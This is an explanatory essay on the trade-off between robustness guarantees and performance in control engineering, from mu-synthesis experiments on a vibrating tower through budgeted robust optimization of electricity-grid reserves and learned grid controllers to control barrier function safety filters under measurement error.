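The main experiment kept the additive uncertainty fixed and varied the multiplicative uncertainty. One series put the multiplicative uncertainty at the input, to represent actuator errors, and the other put it at the output, to represent sensor errors. For each level of multiplicative uncertainty, the researchers raised the performance requirement until μ was about 1, which gave the tightest guarantee they could find.

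| Assumed error | Input: predicted | Input: measured | Output: predicted | Output: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.077 | 0.087 | same design | same design |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| 2.25% | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| 4% | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| 7.29% | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 0.141 | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| 14.44% | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
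| 17% | 0.238 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.086 |
| 20.25% | 0.256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.097 |
| 25% | 0.345 | 0.161 | 0.129 | 0.106 |

With the controller designed for 0 per cent input error, the tower vibrated more than the predicted worst case, 0.087 against 0.077, so the guarantee was false. The design for 1 per cent input error also missed its prediction. The final μ values were about 2 per cent above 1, which is too little to explain either miss, so the tower or the air jet must have behaved in a way the design did not allow for. Both controllers were still stable and removed more than 90 per cent of the peak, because the additive uncertainty protected them against the fast vibrations that had ruined the noise-only designs.

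From 2.25 per cent upwards, every controller performed better than predicted. This doesn't prove that these uncertainty sets covered the model's error, because a guarantee applies to every disturbance in its class and the test used only a single air jet sweeping through a narrow range of frequencies. Balas and Doyle concede in the conference paper that the next set of experiments might invalidate their model.

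The best input design, at 2.25 per cent, cut the largest peak by a factor of 13.7. Of the designs whose predictions held, it also had the smallest allowance for error. Unlike in the boiler example, assuming too little error did not improve performance. With the design for 0 per cent, the guarantee was false and the structure vibrated about a fifth more than with the design for 2.25 per cent. A controller tuned very finely to a slightly wrong model can lose performance, so a modest allowance for error may improve performance overall.

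Beyond that level, more caution worsened measured performance, but it worsened the guarantee faster. As the assumed input error rose from 2.25 to 25 per cent, the predicted peak grew by a factor of 3.8 and the measured peak by a factor of 2.2. At 25 per cent, the guarantee allowed more than twice the measured vibration, so anyone judging the controller by the guarantee alone would have thought it much worse than it was.

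The measured figures do not rise steadily with the assumed error. The design for 20.25 per cent beat the designs for 10 and 14.44 per cent, and Balas and Doyle do not explain why. They give one measurement for each controller and do not indicate how much it would vary if repeated, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. But the 2.25 per cent design performed best in both series, so its lead is less likely to be luck.

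These comparisons are all between robust designs, so they do not show whether a controller with a guarantee can perform as well as one without. An earlier experiment on a truss at the aerospace company TRW is closer to that test. According to Balas, the company's engineers reduced the truss's vibration by a factor of 28 with an older frequency-based method. A controller designed with μ reduced it by a factor of 37, and another by a factor of 48 after the designers added information about how the disturbance affected the structure. This account comes from the side whose method did better, but in at least this case, accounting for model error went together with better performance on real hardware.

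### Input error against output error

Allowing for error at the output worsened performance much less than allowing for it at the input. With 25 per cent error assumed at the output, the predicted score was 0.129 and the measured score 0.106, compared with 0.345 and 0.161 for the same percentage at the input. Raising the assumed output error from 1 to 17 per cent hardly changed the measured score, which went from 0.085 to 0.086.

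In a system with one input and one output, it makes no difference whether a percentage error is placed at the input or the output, because P(1 + δ) and (1 + δ)P are equal. With several channels, the two can differ greatly. A machine might have a strong channel that multiplies its input by ten and a weak one that leaves its input unchanged. If a tenth of the weak channel's command leaks into the strong actuator, the strong channel multiplies the leak by ten, and the unwanted motion is as large as the motion the weak channel was meant to produce. To cover this 10 per cent input error with output uncertainty, the engineer would have to assume an output error of 100 per cent.

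Balas and Doyle think output uncertainty worked well on the tower because the model's real errors were at the output. They had fitted the model to one actuator at a time, which captured each actuator's effect better than the pattern of motion across the three sensors. They conclude that putting uncertainty in the right place, at "some reasonable level", matters more than its exact amount, and that location and structure "may be as important as the level".

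The experiment supports well the claim that it matters where the error is assumed to enter. At 25 per cent assumed error, the guaranteed peak is 2.7 times larger for input error than for output error, a gap far too big to be noise in one measurement. But the errors appeared at the output partly because of how the model was fitted. A different fitting method might have put more of the error at the input, and output uncertainty would then have been the wrong kind to use. An engineer therefore cannot rely on the smaller peak for output uncertainty on another machine without finding out where that machine's errors are.

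The evidence on how much the structure of the uncertainty matters is weaker. The researchers' multiplicative uncertainty allowed errors to cross between channels. Excluding those errors changed μ by only 1 to 3 per cent, so they kept the cruder description. They also say that combining all the uncertainties and the performance requirement into one unstructured block would have made the controllers overly conservative. The theory gives good reason to expect this, but they report no such controller for comparison.

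Their statement that the level matters less holds only for output error and for measured performance. For input error, raising the assumed level from 1 to 25 per cent made the guaranteed peak more than four times larger, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the certificate. The conference paper's abstract gives a stricter conclusion from the same data, that high performance requires tight uncertainty bounds.

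### Later tests of the lesson

The tower experiments did not test one important kind of structure, the knowledge that an uncertain quantity is a real number. A spring's stiffness might be 0.5 or 1.5, but it cannot be a complex number, which would mean the spring's force was out of step with its movement. When Balas wrote his thesis, the design procedure could not use this fact directly, so engineers had to replace real parameters with complex ones. The enlarged set included springs that feed energy into the system on every cycle, which no passive spring can do.

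Vasconcelos, Athans and colleagues, in *Uncertainty vs Performance Trade-offs in Robust Feedback Control*, later measured how much performance this loses in a simulation of three carts joined by springs. They used an extended version of D-K iteration that can handle real parameters. As the uncertainty in one spring grew from almost nothing to 75 per cent, their measure of guaranteed performance, where higher is better, fell from 223 to 23. When they treated the same spring as complex, ignoring the known fact that its parameter is real, the measure fell to 5.3, a further factor of more than four. The finer structure made a difference of 1 to 3 per cent on the tower, so the value of structure evidently depends a great deal on which fact the engineer leaves out.

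The results also suggest that it matters where the uncertainty is. A 50 per cent uncertainty in the mass of one cart reduced the guaranteed performance by 8 per cent, while the same percentage in the spring reduced it by 71 per cent. The spring has a larger effect because one of the two actuators can influence the second cart mainly through it. When the designers gave more importance to the position of the cart with the uncertain mass, uncertainty in that mass reduced the guaranteed performance more, so the effect of an uncertainty depends on the task as well as on the machine.

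The mathematical form used to describe model error can add or remove conservatism. Engineers usually collect data while a controller is already keeping the machine stable, so any model that would be unstable under that controller cannot be the real machine. An ordinary additive set may still include such models. *A Robust-Control-Relevant Perspective on Model Order Selection* (van Herpen, Oomen and Bosgra, 2011) describes errors in a form that excludes them. With suitable scaling, the worst-case performance under the existing controller is no worse than the nominal performance plus the size of the largest error. For that controller, a constant error bound works as well as one that varies with frequency, and only a better nominal model improves the guarantee. For a newly designed controller, a bound that varies with frequency generally helps again.

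The most direct test on hardware came from NASA's Langley Research Center, where Lim and Cox used five electromagnets to hold a small magnetic cylinder in the air (*Experimental Robust Control Studies on an Unstable Magnetic Suspension System*). Unlike the Caltech tower, which only sways if the controller does nothing, this system is unstable without control. They placed an aluminium ring above the cylinder to create eddy currents that the model did not include. They then compared two descriptions of the error, a multiplicative one at the input that reflected how eddy currents arise and an additive one that did not.

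With a nominal model derived from physics, the multiplicative uncertainty improved command tracking when the ring was present. The additive uncertainty made tracking worse than it was under a design with almost no allowance for error. Describing the error wrongly therefore did more harm here than in the Caltech experiment, where a poorly placed allowance reduced performance but still left a controller that worked well. However, the test does not fully separate the effect of the type of uncertainty from that of its amount. The additive design missed its target by a factor of 2.6, the worst of any controller, so Lim and Cox may also have asked for more robustness than the system could provide.

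Lim and Cox repeated the comparison with a nominal model fitted to measurements. This model was accurate enough that adding a substantial allowance for error only reduced performance. The crude model with a suitable allowance did about as well as the accurate model without one. An engineer who cannot measure a machine thoroughly, such as a spacecraft before launch, may therefore be able to make up for much of the missing accuracy with a good description of the likely errors. Writing that description takes judgement. Lim and Cox knew that the eddy currents would mostly affect the cylinder's pitch, so they gave that axis 40 times the weight of the others in their multiplicative model, a figure they admit was arbitrary.

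## Electricity grids: how much forecast error to insure against

The operator of an electricity grid has to decide a day ahead how much error in the weather forecast to insure against. Large thermal power stations take hours to start, so the operator chooses today which of them will run tomorrow, a decision known as unit commitment. Tomorrow's demand and the output of wind and solar farms are still uncertain, so the operator also pays some plants to hold back capacity, known as reserve, that they can release at short notice. Every extra megawatt of reserve costs money. The operator may have to disconnect customers if it holds too little, but if it holds too much, customers pay for plants that burn fuel and deliver little.

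The nominal model here is the forecast, and the uncertainty set is the collection of forecast errors that the reserve must cover.

### From the full worst case to a budget

Suppose a grid has 200 wind and solar farms, and each may produce up to 1 MW more or less than forecast. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed the most cautious kind of plan, one that still works if every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. For this grid, it requires 200 MW of reserve. The guarantee assumes no probabilities and holds as long as no farm misses its forecast by more than 1 MW. But 200 MW is an expensive reserve to hold if the farms hardly ever all fall short together.

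*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) lets the planner choose a number Γ, called the budget of uncertainty. The planner expresses each error as a fraction of its limit, ignores the signs and adds the fractions. The plan must work whenever this total is at most Γ. A planner who sets Γ to 0 relies on the forecast completely, and one who sets it to 200 gets Soyster's worst-case plan. Since the 200 farms are identical, the reserve needed is Γ megawatts.

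Bertsimas and Sim also showed that the reserve will usually be enough even when the errors exceed the budget, because surpluses at some farms offset shortfalls at others. If the n errors are independent and symmetric (a shortfall of any size is as likely as an equal surplus), the probability of running out is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). To prove this for identical farms, let z be one farm's shortfall in megawatts, between −1 and 1.

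1. For any positive number θ, the probability that the total shortfall reaches Γ is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average value of e^(θ × total shortfall). This is Markov's inequality.
2. If the errors are independent, that average is the product of n separate averages, one for each farm.
3. If each error is symmetric, each of those averages is at most e^(θ²/2).
4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nθ²/2 − θΓ). This is smallest when θ = Γ/n, which gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

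With 200 farms, a Γ of about 43 lowers the bound to 1 per cent. The operator can then hold 43 MW of reserve instead of 200 MW if it accepts that the reserve may fall short in at most one hour in a hundred.

The bound is itself cautious. If each error is spread evenly between −1 and 1 MW, the total error has a standard deviation of about 8 MW, and the probability of a shortfall of at least 43 MW is less than one in a million. Even if every farm misses by exactly 1 MW in one direction or the other, the probability is only about 0.1 per cent.

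With evenly spread errors, the budgeted set, with its budget of 43, almost never contains the actual errors, because the 200 errors add up to about 100 when their signs are ignored. The reserve is still sufficient because surpluses cancel shortfalls. This cancellation protects the grid-wide total but may not protect a single transmission line, since a shortfall in the east and an equal surplus in the west still send power across the line between them. Planners must therefore apply the bound to each line limit separately. If the errors are independent, they can keep the chance of breaking any of 1,000 such limits below 1 per cent by allowing each a chance of at most one in 100,000, which raises the budget only from 43 to 68.

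### One weather front

Forecast errors at neighbouring wind farms are seldom independent, because the same weather passes over all of them. In the extreme case, an early front causes the same forecast error at all 200 farms. If that shared error is spread evenly between −1 and 1 MW per farm, the total shortfall exceeds 43 MW about 39 per cent of the time, so the certificate's limit of 1 per cent does not hold.

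Much weaker dependence is enough to break the 1 per cent guarantee. With evenly spread errors and a roughly bell-shaped total, it fails once the correlation between each pair of farms exceeds about 0.02. At 0.05, the risk of the reserve running out is nearly 6 per cent. An engineer comparing two farms could easily dismiss a correlation of 0.05 as noise, but its effect adds up across the 19,900 pairs among 200 farms. Bias can also break the guarantee. If every farm misses by 1 MW and falls short 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the average total shortfall is already 40 MW, and the reserve runs out about two times in five.

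The saving of 157 MW therefore came from an assumption about how the errors are linked, which can be wrong just as a forecast can. Bertsimas (2011), a survey of robust optimization, recommends the method partly because it may be the only reasonable one when planners have no probability distribution for the errors. The survey also presents the budget as a way to trade robustness against performance, with a matching level of probabilistic protection. For the 200 farms, however, the planner can do without probabilities only by holding enough reserve for the whole set, because the 1 per cent figure assumes that the errors are independent.

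An obvious repair is to build the dependence into the set. Suppose the farms fall into ten weather regions of 20, with all the farms in a region moving together and the regions independent of one another. The set then contains ten errors of up to 20 MW each, and the same formula requires about 192 MW for a 1 per cent risk. The guarantee is valid, but the reserve is almost as large as Soyster's. If the regional errors are evenly spread, roughly 85 MW would be enough, so more than half of the 192 MW is needed only because the bound is conservative. A planner could avoid this excess by using the actual distribution of regional errors, but would then have to justify that distribution.

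The amount of reserve worth buying depends on prices. Suppose reserve costs £10 per megawatt for an hour and each megawatt-hour of disconnected demand costs £6,000. If forecast errors are evenly spread, the average hourly bill is roughly as follows.

| Reserve | Farms independent | All farms move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | £19,500 | £300,000 |
| 24 MW | £260 | £233,000 |
| 43 MW | £430 | £185,000 |
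| 200 MW | £2,000 | £2,000 |

If the farms are independent, 24 MW is the cheapest choice, and Soyster's full worst-case plan of 200 MW costs nearly eight times as much. If they move together, the 43 MW plan costs more than 90 times as much as the 200 MW plan. An operator who believes the farms are usually independent but sometimes share a front should still prefer 200 MW to 43 MW if shared fronts occur in more than about one hour in 118.

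### Committing plants in New England

The study that brought the budget into unit commitment came from a grid operator and two universities. Dimitris Bertsimas and Xu Andy Sun worked with three engineers from ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states of the US, and published *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* in 2013. They split the decision into two stages. First the operator chooses which plants to run. Then the net demand at each point of the network becomes known, and the operator adjusts the output of the plants that are running. In symbols, the method finds

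min over x of [ C(x) + max over d in D of min over y of G(x, d, y) ],

where x is the choice of plants, C is the cost of starting and running them, d is a pattern of net demand, D is the budgeted uncertainty set, y is the adjusted output and G is its cost. The plan guards against the most expensive pattern in D, but it gives the operator credit for being able to respond.

Bertsimas and his colleagues compared the robust method with reserve adjustment, in which the operator plans for the forecast and adds a fixed reserve requirement. That requirement sets how many megawatts to hold in reserve but not where, and reserve behind a congested line cannot reach the customers who need it. The robust method checks each demand pattern against the network, so it places reserve where the network can deliver it. This is another use of structure, and it allows a more cautious plan to cost less than present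 practice.

ISO New England reported that the method was both more reliable and cheaper. On the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) website, it described "sizable savings" in dispatch costs and said that the method stays effective as uncertainty grows. The claim comes from an organisation whose staff helped to develop the method, but which would also bear the consequences of a bad schedule. The budget still needs testing in simulation, because the optimization minimises the worst cost in D, while the operator pays the average cost over real days. The simulated days have to include realistic dependence between errors, since the cheapest budget in the 200-farm example rises from 24 MW to almost 200 MW when the farms' errors move together.

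ISO New England's *ISO-NE's research recognized internationally by INFORMS* (2015) counted almost 300 publications that had cited the study. The operator also told ESIG that it was putting the method into practice in its Do Not Exceed system. A do-not-exceed limit is the most that a wind farm may produce without endangering the grid. The operator calculates it by reversing the usual problem, taking the running plants as given and looking for the widest range of wind output they can absorb. It can then enforce the top of that range by ordering farms to stay below the limit. It can't enforce the bottom, because the wind may drop, so it still needs reserve to cover shortfalls.

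Later research found that the two-stage method wrongly assumes the operator sees the whole day's demand before adjusting anything. A real operator at five o'clock does not know what demand will be at six. Suppose a slow plant can change its output by 20 MW an hour and a fast plant can supply anything from 0 to 30 MW. Demand is 100 MW at five and will be either 60 or 140 MW at six. To reach 140, the slow plant must already be producing at least 90 MW at five. To come down to 60, it must be producing at most 80. The two-stage method certifies the plan because an operator who knew the future could satisfy either case, but a real operator has no safe choice at five. The certificate is false even though the uncertainty set covers the possible demand, because the model assumes the operator knows demand in advance.

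Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, required each hour's decision to depend only on what the operator has seen by then. They restricted the operator's response to simple linear rules to keep the calculation manageable, which can make the plan somewhat more conservative. Their method could still significantly outperform both planning on the forecast and the two-stage method, on cost and reliability, in tests on a 118-bus network (a bus is a connection point) and a real system with 2,736 buses. As with the Caltech tower, performance improved when a false assumption was corrected.

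Operators have a much older budget of their own. Under a rule known as N-1 security, they must keep the grid running after any single component fails. This is in effect an uncertainty set with a budget of one failure, and it has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover a storm that brings down two lines together.

### Learned controllers with penalties

Much of the recent research replaces optimization with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, mainly for speed. Optimizing one day of operation on a small distribution network can take many minutes, while a trained neural network chooses an action in milliseconds.

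*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of such controllers, built with staff from the French, British and German transmission operators. The controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, despite maintenance and, on some grids, random line failures. In one group of tasks, it reroutes power by switching connections inside substations. Human operators rely on experience to do this, because nobody can compute the best configuration of a large grid. The score is the fraction of the month that the grid keeps running.

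On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, a controller trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, survived 74 per cent of the month. Adding a simple rule taken from operators raised this to 99 per cent. Under the rule, the controller does nothing until a line reaches 95 per cent of its capacity, and then the learned network acts. A safety filter usually works the other way round, with the learned controller acting in normal times and a simple rule taking over in danger. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, no learned controller in the main comparison survived more than 29 per cent of the month, with or without the rules.

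Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with constraints, on the smallest grid only. One constraint forbade unmet demand and the splitting of the grid into islands, and the other limited the total number of line overloads. The constrained controllers were poor at keeping the grid running and still often exceeded their limits. Their overloads were even worse than those of the unconstrained controllers. The algorithm, Lagrangian PPO, only penalises violations, as the SAGEflex training did, so a controller that has not learned the task can keep violating the constraints and incurring the penalty. The results therefore don't show how much performance a guarantee would sacrifice. The researchers suggest that the penalties made the task too hard to learn.

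*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer comparison, testing unit commitment directly. Its controllers schedule 54 generators on a 118-bus network for 24 hours, using British demand data.

- PPO without constraints cost £1.58 million a day, but overloaded lines at a rate of 36 per cent and fell short of the required reserve at a rate of 7 per cent.
- Lagrangian PPO cost £3.50 million. It eliminated the reserve shortfalls and cut the overload rate to 6 per cent.
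- A simple rule that starts the cheapest plants first, until they cover demand plus 5 per cent, cost £2.89 million. It ignores line limits.
- Keeping every generator on cost £4.34 million.

Penalising violations more than doubled the cost, and the resulting controller still had no certificate. The unpenalised controller's £1.58 million is a poor measure of what a grid should cost to run, because it was achieved partly by leaving out reserve and overloading lines. As with the boiler, a fair comparison must include the cost of those failures. The penalised controller cost 21 per cent more than the cheapest-first rule, which is nearer to present practice.

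Pan and colleagues also tested the trained controllers on conditions that differed from training, which is the closest any of these grid experiments comes to testing model error. The penalised controller's overload rate rose from 6 to 16 per cent when they reduced the capacity of every line to 85 per cent, and to 9 per cent when they increased demand by 15 per cent. Its reserve shortfalls stayed at zero in both cases. The unconstrained controller's overload rate rose to 49 and 41 per cent respectively. Training with penalties thus left some margin for error, but no one had chosen its size, and it was too small to keep line overloads from rising.

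### Checking actions before they reach the network

A safety filter can do more than a penalty because it changes unsafe actions before they take effect. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025) design one for batteries and buildings whose owners do not have the network's wiring data. They train a model to predict voltages from past measurements, and the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed actions that keeps the predicted voltages within limits.

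The filter treats the prediction as exact, so its uncertainty set contains a single model. If the prediction could be wrong by up to 1 per cent of nominal voltage, the filter would have to keep the predicted voltage between 96 and 104 per cent to guarantee that the actual voltage stays between 95 and 105. With limits of 97 and 103 per cent, the filter could not certify any action if the prediction could be wrong by more than 3 per cent. Engineers would have to calibrate the error bound from data, as later work on quadrotors does.

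Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) make the strongest claim to competitiveness in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*. Their controller operates three electronic devices that move power between the three phases of a local network, which householders and solar panels load unevenly. It uses the devices' equations to calculate actions that stay within their own limits, such as capacity. For the network's voltage limits, it relies on a learned classifier that scores each proposed action as safe or unsafe. If the classifier scores an action as unsafe, a second neural network, called the recourse policy, supplies a replacement.

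The paper derives a "soft guarantee" for the voltages from the classifier's training loss, which is zero only when the classifier is right by a wide margin and at least 1 whenever it is wrong. The average loss is therefore at least as large as the rate of wrong classifications, and the paper uses this average as an upper bound on the rate of voltage violations. The proof assumes that every replacement action would itself be classified as safe, but the controller does not check this. If the recourse policy supplies an action that the classifier would rightly have rejected, the voltage breaks its limit without any classification error, and the bound does not account for the violation.

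A second bound in the paper is wrong as written. The claim is that, of the actions that cause a violation, at most a fraction ε/(1 + δ) score at least δ, where ε is the average loss. But the proof assumes that every executed action scores at least 0, so when δ is 0 that fraction is 100 per cent, however small ε is. The argument does establish the weaker result that at most a fraction ε/(1 + δ) of all actions both score at least δ and cause a violation.

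In simulations of eight test days, the controller broke the voltage limits in about two of 3,840 three-minute steps (0.05 per cent), and by no more than 0.4 per cent of nominal voltage. Its average reward was 0.957 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.989 for AC optimal power flow, which optimizes the full equations of the network. Most of the difference came from balancing the phases at the substation, where the learned controller lacked data on power flows along the lines. Four other learned controllers, two of them with penalties for violations, scored between 0.929 and 0.935 and broke the limits more.

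The safer controller also performed best among the learned ones, so safety does not seem to have reduced performance in this test. But Hussain and colleagues also trained it on solutions from the optimal power flow program, which the other four did not have, and those examples may explain its advantage as much as the safety check does. "Near parity" with the optimizer is also easy to overstate, because the scores varied little and even the controller with the worst violations came within about 6 per cent of the optimizer.

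The comparison with optimal power flow is closest to the first meaning of "competitive", a contest with the best safe controller that knows the true system. The optimizer had the exact network equations, but the problem has many local optima, and the solver may stop at one that is not the best. Utilities also don't use this method today. It took 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day and often failed to finish. Hussain and colleagues describe present practice as voltage regulators, switched capacitor banks and rebalancing by hand, but they did not run a comparison with those.

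The test also did not include model error in the network. The demand and solar data for the test days were new to the controller, but the simulated wires were the same in training and testing, as they were in the SAGEflex experiments. The soft guarantee uses the classifier's average loss measured under these conditions, and that average may no longer apply if the utility rewires a street.

The training also assumes, as the 43 MW reserve does, that forecast errors are independent. The simulator draws each load and each solar site's output separately from its own forecast range. With separate draws, output at all six solar sites falls in the lowest fifth of its range about once in 15,600 steps, or roughly once a month. A bank of cloud that the forecast missed could push all six that low in one afternoon and keep them there for hours, and the controller would have trained on almost no such cases.

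## Barrier-function filters: bounds that leave no safe action

The voltage filters of the last section predicted what an action would do and checked the result. Robots and aircraft more often use a control barrier function, a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes, the condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

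where α is a positive constant, or more generally any increasing function of h that is zero at zero. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe and always meets the condition stays safe. A function h is a valid barrier function only if some available action meets the condition at every safe state.

A small boat above a weir must stay upstream of a line of buoys. Let h be its distance from the buoys in metres and u its speed towards them through the water. In still water ḣ = −u, and with α = 0.5 per second the condition is u ≤ 0.5h. The boat may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only 0.5 from 1 metre away. If a learned controller outputs 0.8 at a distance of 1 metre, the filter minimises (u − 0.8)² over the speeds that meet the condition and that the engine can deliver, which reduces the speed to 0.5.

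For most machines the condition has the form au + b ≥ 0, where a is the effect of the action u on ḣ and b is the sum of the other terms, including αh. For the boat, a = −1 and b = 0.5h. A computer can find an action that satisfies such a condition many times a second.

The filter guarantees only that h stays positive, so the original controller's other guarantees may not hold while the filter is active. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) gives an example from flight control. The original controller exceeded the pitch-rate limits, and a filter kept the aircraft within them. But while the filter was active, there was no longer a guarantee on how much model error the loop could tolerate.

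### Margins and weak engines

If an unknown current can carry the boat towards the buoys at up to W metres per second, the condition tightens to u ≤ 0.5h − W. With W = 0.2, the boat must stop 0.4 metres from the buoys and back away if it comes any closer. This applies even on a day without current, when the boat could safely go closer.

The same idea works in discrete time. The filter in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) predicts the next value of h with the nominal model, subtracts a margin c, and requires the result to be at least a fixed fraction of the present h. The actual next value also meets this requirement as long as the model overestimates it by no more than c. Engineers can adjust c from data.

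Suppose the boat's engine can reverse at no more than 0.3 metres per second. If the engineer assumes W = 0.4, the filter permits no speed once the boat is within 0.2 metres of the buoys. A current that strong would carry the boat downstream at 0.1 metres per second even at full reverse. But if the actual current never exceeds 0.2, the boat can always hold its position, and the filter permits no speed only because the assumed bound is too wide.

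Several safety requirements can also constrain the same actuator. The two-wheeled robot in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* has to limit both its position and its tilt with a single torque. Each requirement sets a lower or an upper limit on the torque, and so does the motor. If the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit, no torque satisfies them all. Every allowance for error moves these limits closer together.

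That robot estimates the disturbance as it runs, which allows a smaller margin than guarding against the largest possible disturbance. In the long run, the error in its estimate is at most

ω/λ + κw,

where ω is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change, λ is the speed of the estimator, w is the bound on model error and κ measures how much model error the estimator mistakes for disturbance. A faster estimator shrinks ω/λ but leaves κw unchanged, so an engineer cannot remove the allowance for model error by estimating the disturbance more quickly. The filter also assumes that the estimation error and the model error can both be at their worst at once, although one partly causes the other. The paper acknowledges that the resulting set may be wider than the true one.

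### Empty because the set is crude

Treating linked errors as independent can do more than waste some performance. Let ξ be an unknown number between −1 and 1, and let the condition be

a(ξ)u + b(ξ) ≥ 0, with a(ξ) = ξ and b(ξ) = −ξ.

The left side equals ξ(u − 1), which is zero for every ξ if u = 1, so that action is safe. If the filter is given only that a and b each lie between −1 and 1, it has to allow for a = 1 with b = −1, which requires u to be at least 1, and for a = −1 with b = −1, which requires u to be at most −1. No action satisfies both requirements, even though the second pair can never occur.

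Measuring ξ more precisely doesn't help. Even if ξ is known to lie within 0.01 of zero, the independent treatment has no solution, because its worst case, −0.01(|u| + 1), is negative for every u. The structured singular value avoids the same kind of overcaution in linear systems. However, the safe action here has no margin for error, since an actuator that delivered 1.01 instead of 1 would violate the condition for every negative ξ.

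*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives a less delicate example. A system's state x must stay between −1 and 1. The sensor reads 1, but the true value may be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. The effect of the control reverses at 1, so a positive u pushes the state outwards if x is below 1 and inwards if x is above 1. Across the possible states, a runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 and b from about −0.1 to 0.5. A filter that treats a and b as independent finds no solution, because for either sign of u it assumes a value of b that makes the control push outwards.

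b is negative only when x is above about 1.03, where a positive u pushes the state back towards safety. Where a positive u pushes outwards, b is large enough to offset it. Tan and colleagues point out that u = 2 satisfies the condition for every possible state. Any u from about 0.5 to 2.4 also does, which leaves a real actuator plenty of room for error.

Their method finds such actions automatically.

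1. For the current measurement, it works out which pairs (a, b) are possible. In the example they form a short curve.
2. It fills in the curve to make a convex shape, which includes every mixture of the possible pairs. This rules out no safe action, because if two pairs satisfy au + b ≥ 0 for some u, any mixture of them does too.
3. It encloses the shape in a polygon. Each side i gives an inequality Cᵢ·(a, b) ≤ dᵢ.
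4. To show that u is safe, it looks for weights λᵢ ≥ 0 for which the sum of the λᵢCᵢ equals −(u, 1) and the sum of the λᵢdᵢ is at most zero. For any pair in the polygon, au + b is then at least minus the sum of the λᵢdᵢ, which is at least zero.
5. It searches for u and the weights together, choosing the u closest to the proposed action.

The fourth step uses duality, a standard result in optimization, which ensures that suitable weights exist whenever u is safe for the whole polygon. A finite calculation replaces a separate check for each of infinitely many states. The only remaining conservatism comes from the gap between the polygon and the true shape, which shrinks as the polygon is given more sides.

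Tan and colleagues simulated a simple system with polygons built from 16 directions. An ordinary barrier filter, which treats the measurement as exact, broke the safety limit at any error above zero. An earlier method, the measurement-robust barrier function, had no solution for errors above 0.1, while their own method stayed safe at every level tested. The earlier method assumes that a and b each change at their maximum rates between the measured state and the true one. Its safety margin also grows with the size of u, so when a is small compared with the measurement error, increasing u never helps.

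In a second test, on a model of a Segway, the researchers replaced the polygon with an ellipsoid fitted around the values of a and b at 1,000 sampled states. The simulated vehicle stayed safe, but an ellipsoid fitted to samples may leave out the values at an unsampled state, so the certificate in that test is weaker than the theory suggests.

### When measurement is too poor

The duality method finds a safe action if there is one, but it doesn't stop the system from moving to a state where there is none. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) shows that this can happen even when a controller with perfect measurements could keep the system safe forever.

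One of their examples is a state x that has to stay between −1 and 1 but drifts away from the centre, with ẋ = x + u. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the condition is

1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

If x is known exactly, the controller pushes back towards the centre. Now suppose the sensor reads 0 but may be wrong by up to 0.6. If x is really 0.6, the condition requires u to be at most about −0.07, and if x is −0.6, it requires u to be at least about 0.07, so no single action satisfies both. For a reading of 0, one action can satisfy the condition for every possible x only if the maximum sensor error is at most about 0.58.

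That limit depends partly on the engineer's choice of α. With α = 10, which lets the state approach the edge much faster, a reading of 0 still permits some action for errors up to about 0.91. Once the error reaches 1, no α leaves a permitted action, because the system could be at either edge and the two edges need opposite pushes.

Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that this conflict cannot arise if pushing in one direction never lowers h anywhere in the safe region. A large enough push in that direction then works for every possible state, provided the actuator has no limit.

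Their main example lacks this property. It behaves like a weight on a damped spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, and must stay outside an ellipse around its resting point, even though the spring pulls it there. With perfect measurement, the function h = x₁² + x₂² − ½x₁x₂ − 1 is a valid barrier function. The researchers allowed an error of up to 0.5 in both position and velocity and ran the filter of Tan and colleagues. From several starting points, the simulated weight moved into a region where no action was safe for every state it could have been in. With this much error, it is impossible to construct a measurement-robust barrier function for the system.

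The remedy is to keep the system away from states where the right direction to push is uncertain. Here a = 2x₂ − ½x₁, and a second barrier requires a to be at least a small positive number ε. Inside that smaller region, a positive push always raises both h and the second barrier, so a large enough push satisfies both. Other systems may need a third barrier to protect the second, and so on, which is why the framework is called recursive. With ε = 0.1 and random errors of up to 0.5, the simulated weight avoided both the forbidden ellipse and the region without solutions. A mirror-image version handles starting points where a is negative.

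In this example, the smaller region severely restricts how the weight can move. Keeping a above 0.1 means keeping x₂ above ¼x₁ + 0.05. Since x₂ is the velocity, once x₁ is greater than −0.2 the weight has to keep moving in the same direction forever, and after it passes zero its distance must at least double every 2.8 units of time. The actuator also has to push harder and harder to overcome the stretching spring. The theorem is correct because it assumes an actuator without limits, but any real actuator would eventually be too weak, and few users would want a machine that keeps moving away.

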